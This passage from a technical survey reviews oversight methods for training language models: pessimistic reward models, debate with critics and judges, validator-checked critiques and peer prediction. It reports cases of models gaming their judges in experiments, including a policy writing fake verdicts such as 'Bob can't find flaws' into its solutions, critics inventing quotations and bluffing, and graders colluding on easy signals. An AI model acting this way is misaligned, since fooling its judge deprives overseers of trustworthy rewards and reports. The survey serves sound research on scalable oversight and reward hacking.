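The preference loss is the one used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate grader. The second term is the standard supervised loss for imitating examples. Developers were already adding this term to DPO, and the derivation explains it as the effect of an adversarial grader. η sets how adversarial the grader is.

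In a small example from the paper, restated with S, P and H, the only data point is one comparison in which S beats P. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy never gives P, regardless of how it divides its responses between S and H, so the policy could give H half the time. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the imitation term rewards only S, and the policy always gives S.

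Liu, Lu and colleagues also bound how far the policy can fall below any competing policy. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, and the data need to cover only the competitor and the baseline. A policy can therefore compete with S without any data on H. But the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible score. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem shows how the error shrinks with more data but is too loose to estimate the error for a typical dataset.

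The measured improvements were small. With GPT-4 as the judge, two models of about seven billion parameters trained with the extra term won 56% and 54% of comparisons against the same models trained with DPO. Each figure comes from 150 examples, too few to rule out chance. Scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92.

### Lucky bad responses and unlucky good ones

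*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways sparse data can mislead a policy. In the first, Type I reward hacking, a bad response looks good by chance. Suppose the data contain many comparisons of S with P but only one of S with H. Under the Bradley–Terry model, H wins that comparison 31% of the time, and a method that trusts the result may then learn to give H. The paper constructs a three-response case in which DPO and several related methods fall at least 0.15 below the best available policy at least about 10% of the time, even though the data cover the best response well.

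Pessimism helps here because a single comparison rules out few rewards. Many that give H a low score still fit the data, and the grader can choose one of them. The paper's pessimistic method, POWER, finds the best policy here if its weight on pessimism is more than roughly 4.7/N, where N is the number of comparisons.

Type II reward hacking is the reverse. Suppose the initial policy already gives S, but S appears in only one comparison and loses it to P, which happens 43% of the time. Training then moves the policy away from S. Pessimism doesn't help, because nothing in the grader's objective favors scoring a poorly covered response generously. In another three-response case, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER can lose more than 0.2 in gold reward whatever its settings.

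Their remedy gradually changes the preference labels during training, moving each label towards a value at which its pair no longer changes the policy. Pairs that appear often affect the policy before this happens, while for rare pairs the policy keeps its initial preferences. They call the combined method POWER-DL. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 for models with eight billion parameters.

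| Preference data | DPO | DPO with imitation | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs, other models' responses | 18.5% | 18.3% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Same prompts, model's own responses | 40.9% | 39.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| 61,000 pairs, other models' responses | 22.5% | 19.1% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Same prompts, model's own responses | 44.2% | 46.0% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Adding the imitation term to DPO helped in only one of the four settings, which is weaker support for the term than Liu, Lu and colleagues found. POWER did better, but it also divides by response length. SimPO, which divides by length without pessimism, scored 25.4%, 43.2%, 24.4% and 43.2%, so dividing by length accounts for much of POWER's advantage in the first three settings.

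A different baseline might also protect against Type II errors. POWER's baseline is the set of preferred responses in the data. If the baseline were instead the initial policy, and the allowed rewards still included the gold reward despite the unlucky comparison, then by Cheng and colleagues' argument the policy couldn't end up worse than it started. But the policy would be slower to move away from a poor starting point.

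### Newer pessimistic graders

Several later papers replace the search for a worst reward with a formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each response as uncertain and derive the cautious score

−β · log( average of e^(−r/β) )

where the average is over the possible rewards and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If H is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9, it scores 0.45 when β is very large, 0.35 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. Taking the mean of several graders and taking their minimum are the two extremes of this formula, and subtracting a multiple of the variance is an approximation to it. If every grader gives H 0.9, the formula also gives 0.9.

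The other designs differ mainly in how they describe uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* estimates it from the grader's last-layer representation, and reports better results in dialogue and summarisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its regulariser is equivalent to choosing the worst reward within a confidence region, if the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

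*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) keeps the game but trains the grader first. The grader plays against a simple policy that samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers then freeze the grader and train the final policy on it, in principle without a further penalty. Freezing works in the three-response game at w = 10, where S outscores P. At w = 4, S and P have equal scores at equilibrium, so a new policy could learn to choose P. A KL penalty removes such ties because each grader then has only one optimal policy.

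In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism when choosing among finished responses. They train a small network to predict the grader's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from each response's score. The features of an unusual response are harder to predict, so its score drops more. A three-billion-parameter model answered each question 512 times, and the table shows how often the selected answer was correct.

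| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Grader's score minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the grader altogether worked best. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers, which would not help if H looked typical.

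### The price of caution

A direct test of the worst-case game comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their set contains every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the grader's score on the baseline's behaviour, the condition Laidlaw and colleagues used. They solve for the worst reward exactly, which gives

(J_g(π) − J_g(base)) / σ_g ≥ ρ · z − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − z²)

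where z is the policy's gain in score over the baseline, divided by σ_r. With the flawed grader and the baseline that gives S 50% of the time, P 49% and H 1%, this raises the guaranteed gain from moving entirely to S from 0.08 to 0.11.

In that example, only two rewards have the right correlation with the grader and the same mean and spread as the gold reward. One is the gold reward itself, and the other scores S, P and H at 0.75, 0.51 and 1.73. The most cautious policy gives S 97% of the time and H 3% of the time, which guarantees a gain of 0.13. It includes a little H in case H is extremely valuable.

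Liu, Sun and Zheng compared policies trained for the worst case to policies trained using the earlier χ² penalty. The figures are gains over the baseline, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the baseline.

| Task | χ² penalty: gold reward | χ² penalty: worst case | Worst-case training: gold reward | Worst-case training: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
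| Pandemic control | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Glucose monitoring | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst case, but it reduced the gain in gold reward by about a quarter in traffic and a third with the language model. The comparison somewhat favours the χ² penalty because the researchers chose its strength using the gold reward, which developers wouldn't have.

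Every worst-case figure is negative, although a policy that copied the baseline would score exactly 0. So training didn't solve the game, and none of these policies was guaranteed to improve on the baseline, even where the gold reward rose substantially. A policy that solved the game might have stayed much closer to the baseline.

Caution also depends on what the data cover. If the baseline never gives a response, the correlation condition doesn't constrain that response's reward, and the worst reward can make it arbitrarily bad. The policy then has to avoid the response even if it is better than S. The data also need to cover the baseline's own responses. In the opening example, suppose the baseline always gave H instead of P. S would beat it by 0.8 if H is worth 0 but lose to it by 0.1 if H is worth 0.9. The cautious policy would therefore keep giving H, which satisfies the guarantee because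 it is no worse than the baseline.

### Whether the set contains the gold reward

All these guarantees assume that the gold reward is in the set, or close to a reward in it. This requires less than knowing the gold reward. In the opening example, the designers don't need to know whether H is worth 0 or 0.9, only that they haven't excluded the true value. They also don't need to judge each new response the policy produces, as they would if they rewarded the grader for good behaviour.

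But it is still an assumption about the gold reward that the data can't confirm. Comparisons of S with P don't constrain the scores for H, so they fit equally well whether the candidates score H at 0 and 0.9 or at 0.85 and 0.9. A larger set is safer but guarantees less improvement. If the designers added a candidate that scored S at 0.4 and P at 0.5, S would no longer have a guaranteed gain over P, and the policy would stay at P.

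Liu, Sun and Zheng found that a policy's guarantee can fail when the set of rewards is too narrow. In one version of their method, the adversary could change only the weights on known features. In the traffic task, these included speed and acceleration, and the trained policy had a gain of at least 0.20 under every reward in the set. But the gold reward depended on commuting time instead of speed, and when they let the adversary use the gold reward's features, the worst case fell to −0.12. In pandemic control, it fell from 0.65 to −0.17 after they added a political cost omitted from the original features.

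More data helps only if the labels reflect the gold reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, which can arise even when the grader fits its data well. Suppose people compare H with S and P thousands of times but mistakenly judge H to be worth 0.9. The rewards that fit these judgements will all score H near 0.9, and each new comparison will narrow the set around that mistake. The pessimistic policy will then choose H for a supposedly guaranteed gain of about 0.4 over P, when it actually loses 0.5.

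## A zero-sum critic with a separate judge

In the last section, data limited the scores that a hostile grader could give. In debate, the hostile player gives no scores. Debate splits the grader into a critic, which reads the policy's response and argues against it, and a judge, which reads the response and the argument and sets the reward. If the judge gives the policy a reward of r, between 0 and 1, the critic gets 1 − r, so the policy and critic play a constant-sum game. The judge has no payoff, and training does not change it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate in 2018.

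Suppose the judge would give the flawed grader's scores if it read only the response. The critic chooses whichever critique lowers the score most.

| Response | Gold reward | Score without a critic | Score after the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| H | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The critic can expose H, because the judge recognises the deception when the critic points to it. The critic can only quibble with S. The policy gives S in every equilibrium, because S guarantees it at least 0.7 whatever the critic writes, while the critic would hold it to 0.4 or less if it gave P or H.

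This critic has the same payoff as the plain zero-sum grader, which scored everything 0. The critic can't do that because it writes critiques instead of setting scores, and a critique lowers a score only if it convinces the judge. If the judge believed every critique, all three scores would fall to 0 and the collapse would return.

The critic doesn't have to be fair, or even honest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about a Google DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Developers deploy only the policy's response, so a false critique does harm only if it misleads the judge.

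*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets a formal standard for success in debate, requiring every equilibrium of the game to lead the policy to answer almost all questions correctly. The judge can get individual debates wrong, as long as the payoffs favour correct answers on average. A constant-sum payoff isn't enough to meet this standard, because if S and P both scored 0.5 after the critic's best attack, always giving P would also be an equilibrium.

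### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate could let a judge supervise work that it can't check as a whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a policy that writes a large software change. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, and the policy traces through the code to defend it. The critic then disputes a single step that calls a library. The policy cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

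This works if the critic can find the flaw, but a dishonest policy can hide it. Suppose the policy claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both players can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but neither can find them. The policy divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these subclaims must be false, but the critic can only guess which. The policy then divides the chosen range into ten, and does the same once more with the next choice. A critic that guesses each time has a one in a thousand chance of following the flaw to the end. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

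Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, changes what the critic has to do. The critic becomes an estimator, which gives probabilities instead of finding the flaw. The policy, or prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. The policy answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The policy gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
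2. The policy says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The policy picks one subclaim, and the players repeat the second step on it.
4. When the subclaims are simple enough, a human judge settles the last one directly.

In each round, the policy's payoff is

weight · direction · (outcome − estimator's earlier probability)

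and the estimator's payoff is the negative of this. The direction is 1 if the policy said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. In the last round, the outcome is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it is a random draw based on the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims. The earlier rounds therefore test whether the estimator is consistent, and only the last tests whether it is right.

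In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true and state that exactly one is false. Suppose the judge could settle a subclaim at this stage. If the policy picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The policy gains nothing from hiding the flaw unless it can tell where the flaw is.

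### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, using d for the number of times the debate breaks a claim down and ρ for a measure of how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. The weight on the payoffs grows by a factor of ρ each round.

- Completeness: if the policy can answer every subclaim and its argument isn't too sensitive, telling the truth earns it an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
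- Soundness: for any policy, some estimator with moderately more compute holds the policy's average payoff to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

An estimator that gives a false estimate for the original claim must either keep giving false estimates until the judge detects one, or switch to accurate estimates and incur a penalty for the inconsistency. Because the weights grow, either loss is larger than anything the estimator gained earlier.

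With ρ = 4 and d = 2, a truthful policy earns at least 0.016 on average, while one that is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.011 plus η. The gap is small, so detecting it takes many debates, but developers can use it to check whether training has worked. If the policy's average payoff is below 0.016, training has failed.

Together, the two results imply that the policy answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium in which it leads. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With the same ρ and d, the policy must be able to answer all the subclaims on all but about one question in 6,400, and the sensitivity condition allows equally few exceptions. The compute bound for the estimator contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is practical only for arguments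 that split into a few parts at a time.

The policy has to move first, although the order of play usually doesn't matter in a zero-sum game. It matters here because the minimax theorem assumes that players can randomise over their strategies, and in this game each player commits to one strategy from a finite set. The soundness proof also needs the policy to be fixed first, because it builds the estimator by querying the policy repeatedly. A truthful policy loses nothing by moving first, since it does well against every estimator. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each policy update.

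### Stable arguments and a reliable judge

The sensitivity condition, ρ-stability, requires that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority means discrediting a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so the claim "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because an error in any step invalidates the proof.

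The estimator can defeat an unstable argument by casting a little doubt on every step, so a policy with the right answer may lose if it can support that answer only with an unstable argument. The protocol still doesn't reward false answers, because soundness doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical subclaims could go to a proof checker, leaving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

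The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. That definition limited changes in each subclaim's probability conditional on the others, while the July 2026 version limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

The judge has to decide only one simple claim per debate, but the proof assumes that verdict is correct. If people consistently misjudged some kind of simple claim, a policy could win by steering debates towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

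Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. They report that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies, and attribute this to a mismatch between equilibrium incentives and gradient-based training. However, they rewarded the estimator for accuracy on labelled subclaims, which makes the game general-sum. Their estimator also sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is better evidence about the problems of small models than about the theorem.

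### Training against a weaker judge

The Google DeepMind experiment used a much simpler debate with a more capable model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both the policy and the critic, with different prompts. The judge was a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the policy soon outperformed.

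The policy wrote a solution, the critic wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excess length. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

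| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Declined steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held up | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Roughly flat | – |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. This two-point gain comes from comparing three pooled runs without a critic to four with one, and the statistical analysis overstates the certainty of the result by treating several solutions to one problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall, because developers without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop training.

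Without a critic, the policy learned to write imaginary verdicts into its solutions. One solution with a wrong answer included the lines "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", where Bob was the critic's name in the prompt, and the judge accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

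With a critic, the policy stopped using these tricks, and the judge checked the mathematics more carefully. In one debate, the critic pointed out that the policy had found a minimum at a value the expression could never reach, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, the critic made a spurious objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the objection and rejected it.

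The payoff affected the players' behavior more than their instructions did. When the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training. By the end it rarely did, just like a critic instructed to argue against every solution. When the researchers instructed the policy to give wrong answers, its accuracy still recovered during training to a similar peak.

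This debate doesn't get the full benefit described in the theory, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right. A flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem again, which is much harder than settling one narrow claim.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. A limit of up to 150 words was enough to prevent this here, but it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error in full.

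Even with the limit, critics wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. The problem was worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its replies to under fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question, and the judge was easy to sway. When the policy could reply to the critique, accuracy with the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy with the normal judge and no reply.

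Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, with a 30-billion-parameter debater and an eight-billion-parameter judge. The policy's accuracy rose throughout training. The policy ended up more accurate than one trained without a critic and less accurate than one trained on true answers, though these results come from a single random seed. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and then condemn it in its last, when the policy could no longer reply.

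Wells and colleagues attribute this to the critic having no incentive to be honest and having the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the policy can show to be spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments is partly due to the problems used. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of its problems, so they limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

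Accuracy can rise despite the critic's bluffs because the policy learns from differences in score. If bluffs cut the score of S to 0.2, P to 0.1 and H to 0.05, the judge rejects S most of the time, but S is still the policy's best response. This fits the earlier evidence that overly strict graders often do less damage than lenient ones. But if bluffs pushed every score to 0, the policy would again have nothing to learn from.

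### Letting a validator decide

The critic can't win with a persuasive but false criticism if a separate judge checks the facts. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific flaw, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. An external validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia or by running a test. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise, the scores are reversed.

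The game replaces a long list of checks with a search for one failure. Let R(y, c) be 1 if response y meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise. A response is fully correct if it meets every requirement, so the policy should maximise

average of [ min over c of R(y, c) ]

If the critic always finds a flaw when there is one, it computes this minimum. The policy then gets a reward of 1 only for a fully correct response, and the developers never have to list the requirements.

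But a perfect critic would bring back part of the plain zero-sum grader's problem. Before training, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote biographies with an average of 22.5 correct facts and 12.0 incorrect ones. A perfect critic would find an error in nearly every biography, so nearly all would get 0 and the policy would learn very little. A critic that picked facts at random would give an average reward of 0.65 and still favour biographies with fewer errors. The method therefore benefits from starting with a critic that often misses errors.

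In the experiment, training raised the share of stated facts that were correct from 65.3% to 88.9% and used 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. A policy trained on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. In programming, the average benchmark score rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on a fixed set of tests produced scores of 52.3 and 55.9, although it used about eleven times as many problems.

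Wu and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model with parts of the system disabled. When the validator gave random verdicts, the share of correct facts fell slightly below the starting model's, from 61.9% to 60.7%. When the critic stayed fixed, the share rose to 82.5%, slightly above the full method's 81.7%. But the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the full method. The validator checks only the claims in the biography, so it can't penalise a policy for leaving out something important.

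A critic trained against one policy may therefore be a poor grader for the next one. In the programming task, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned to avoid them. Kenton and colleagues also found that frozen critics worked no better than no critic. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from optimising the critic along with the policy, but it simulated training by selecting the best of many samples, which may give the policy less opportunity to learn a fixed critic's habits.

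### When the critic talks the judge out of S

Most tasks have no validator for every possible flaw, so debate usually depends on a judge that can be persuaded. It assumes that the judge is more reliable after hearing both sides than before. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies two conditions for this, based on debates without training. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is after hearing only the policy's side. The judge must also treat the critique as a claim to verify instead of repeating it.

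Neither condition follows from the game's payoffs, and true arguments aren't always persuasive. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic directly on correct labels, it learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect this was because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely.

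Suppose S is a long argument, and the critic falsely says that one of its steps fails. The judge can't follow that step, so it lowers S's score to 0.3. P is short enough for the judge to check, so P's score drops only to 0.4.

| | No critic | Critic with only quibbles against S | Critic with a convincing bluff against S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for S | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score for P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
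| Score for H | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy's response | H | S | P |
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With the convincing bluff, the policy gives P in every equilibrium. Debate still improves on this judge alone, which would have rewarded H. But if the judge had initially scored H at 0.7, the policy would have given S without a critic, and adding a critic would have cut the gold reward from 0.8 to 0.5. A reply from the policy would solve the problem if it brought the score for S back above 0.4.

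Developers couldn't detect this from the payoffs. The policy would get 0.4 and the critic 0.6, the same as if P were the best response available. Without an answer key, someone would need to recognise that S was better after the judge had decided otherwise.

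## Payoffs that never consult the truth

Everything that has made these equilibria informative, including an answer key, comes from outside the game. Debate needs a reliable judge, imitation needs an expert, and pessimism needs recorded judgements, all of which take time and money to obtain. Several proposals therefore try to do without them by rewarding the players for agreeing with or predicting each other. No such reward can make an equilibrium informative by itself, as a short argument shows.

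### Swapping the gold rewards

The argument has three premises:

1. Each player's payoff depends only on the responses, the scores and anything else the players produce.
2. The designers choose the payoff rules and the allowed strategies without using information about which responses are good.
3. The payoffs and the allowed strategies determine which outcomes are equilibria.

Suppose S has a gold reward of 0.8 and H has a gold reward of 0, as usual. If we swap these two rewards and change nothing else, every payoff stays the same by the first two premises, so the equilibria stay the same by the third. If the policy always gives S at one of these equilibria, the swap lowers its gold reward from 0.8 to 0.

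A policy that always gives P gets 0.5 either way, but it would get 0 if P's and H's gold rewards were swapped. There are six ways to assign the gold rewards 0.8, 0.5 and 0 to the three responses. Averaged over all six, every response and every mixture of responses gets 0.43. So no payoff of this kind can guarantee more than 0.43, the average from choosing a response at random.

The argument holds whether or not the game is zero-sum and whichever player moves first. It also covers training that never reaches an equilibrium, because the same starting weights and updates produce the same policy in every case.

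A proof checker's verdict depends only on the text of the proof, but it isn't a counterexample because it violates the second premise. Designers use a proof checker because they know they want valid proofs. If they wanted something else, the same checker would reward the wrong responses.

Information about the gold reward therefore has to enter the game somehow. Labels, demonstrations and judges bring it into the payoffs. After the swap, a correct label on H rises from 0 to 0.8, an expert who gave S gives H instead, and a reliable judge reverses its verdict. Restricting the class of rewards builds the information into the grader's allowed strategies. Syed and Schapire, for example, let the grader weight only features that the designers knew to be good. The information can also enter through the models' starting weights, which reflect a great deal of human writing. These weights affect which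 equilibrium training reaches and, if there is a KL penalty, the payoffs.

### Paying graders to agree

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with people. A website that pays for restaurant reviews can't check whether a reviewer enjoyed the food. Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their report matches or predicts other people's reports.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that would fit two graders who each privately judge a response good or bad. Both judge it good 40% of the time, both judge it bad 30% of the time, and they disagree otherwise. If each earns 1 when their reports match, honesty is an equilibrium, because a grader who judges a response good expects the other to agree 73% of the time, and one who judges it bad expects agreement 67% of the time. But the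 graders earn more if both always report "good", because their reports then always match.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 mechanism corrects for this. It pays 1 if the graders' reports on a shared response match and deducts 1 if their reports on two different responses match.

| Graders' strategies | Average pay for matching | Average pay after the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.70 | 0.195 |
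| Both always report "good" | 1 | 0 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| One honest, one swaps | 0.30 | −0.195 |

Honest graders match on 70% of shared responses and, by chance, on 50.5% of unrelated ones. Graders that always report "good" match every time in both comparisons, so the deduction reduces their payoff to 0. Always reporting "good" is still an equilibrium, because a grader whose partner does so averages 0 whatever it reports, but the payoff is lower than for honesty. Such equilibria are more of a threat under plain matching, where they remain stable as the players adapt, as *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows.

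The guarantee holds only if graders expect the same of every response before reading it, don't know which responses count towards the deduction, and care only about their pay. The mechanism can also fail when there are more than two grades. On a five-point scale, a grade of 1 from one reader makes both 1 and 2 more likely from another, so graders can gain by reporting 1 for either. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades from online courses and found that the condition that rules this out held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their own mechanism pays graders for any pair of grades that tend to occur together, and no strategy earns them more than honesty.

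The tie between honest graders and graders that swap their labels is harder to break. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that no mechanism can always reward honesty more than relabelling if it doesn't know how the private judgements are distributed. Honest graders in one population can produce the same reports as label-swapping graders in a population with the opposite judgements, so the mechanism has to reward both equally. This is the swap argument applied to labels instead of gold rewards. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), which extends peer prediction to comparisons, notes that knowing more about the distribution can make it possible to tell the two apart. In the example, a designer who knew that honest graders judge 55% of responses good would notice if the graders reported only 45%.

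Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky for people, because everyone has to coordinate on it. Models that train together for thousands of steps have more chances to coordinate than people do, though they also start out using "good" and "bad" with their ordinary meanings.

A more likely failure is that graders agree on something easier to judge than quality. Suppose half of all responses are long, and both graders report "good" only for the long ones. They match on every shared response and on half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 0.5, more than twice the honest payoff. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Gao and colleagues pointed it out in 2016 and proposed fixing it by checking a random share of reports against the truth.

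Honest graders can also be wrong. If both sincerely judge H to be good, the mechanism rewards them for reporting it, and the policy learns to give H.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score language models' answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model is to give its answer, first without seeing the answer under evaluation and then after reading it. The score is

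log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

An answer that raises the expert's estimate from 1% to 4% scores 2, using base-2 logarithms. An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what others will write, including their mistakes. If all the models have the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher payoff. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, within limits, if there are enough models.

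To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

The payoff didn't use correct answers, but it did use other information. Four copies of one model supplied the answers, and the researchers had instructed only one of them to deceive. In a separate test with a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest models outscored a single deceiver among four, but the deceivers scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, honest models still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there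 were three. When honest models aren't the majority, the information that favours them has to come from what the models learned in pretraining.

The correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject area. It was 0.80 for mathematics but −0.56 for general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness also varied with the expert, from 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert to −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a stronger expert can work out more on its own, so other models' answers help it less. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. Their theorems don't cover collusion, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

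### Players with the same payoff

If the policy and grader received the same payoff, neither would have a reason to deceive the other. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a person and a robot both receive the reward the person cares about. Only the person knows what that reward is, so the robot gains by watching the person and asking questions. The shared payoff is useful because it gives the person a reason to reveal the objective. If neither the policy nor the grader knows the objective, neither can reveal it to the other.

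In *The Consensus Game* (2023), a generator receives an instruction to be correct or incorrect and chooses an answer from a fixed list. A discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can earn 1 every time by using "Honolulu" to mean correct and "Nairobi" to mean incorrect, but they can earn just as much with the meanings reversed.

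The same game could also settle on H for correct and S for incorrect. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) studies a related game and requires the generator to respond differently to the two instructions. This rules out conventions that convey nothing, but the reversed convention still meets the requirement. *The Consensus Game* deals with reversal by adding a term to the payoffs that keeps both players close to their initial policies. Any connection to the truth then comes from the starting weights, so if the initial models already associate H with "correct", the term preserves that error.

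### Learning from majority votes

A simpler form of agreement is a majority vote. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and responses that match it earn a reward. This training reinforces S if the policy starts by giving S 45% of the time and H 40%, and H if the percentages are reversed.

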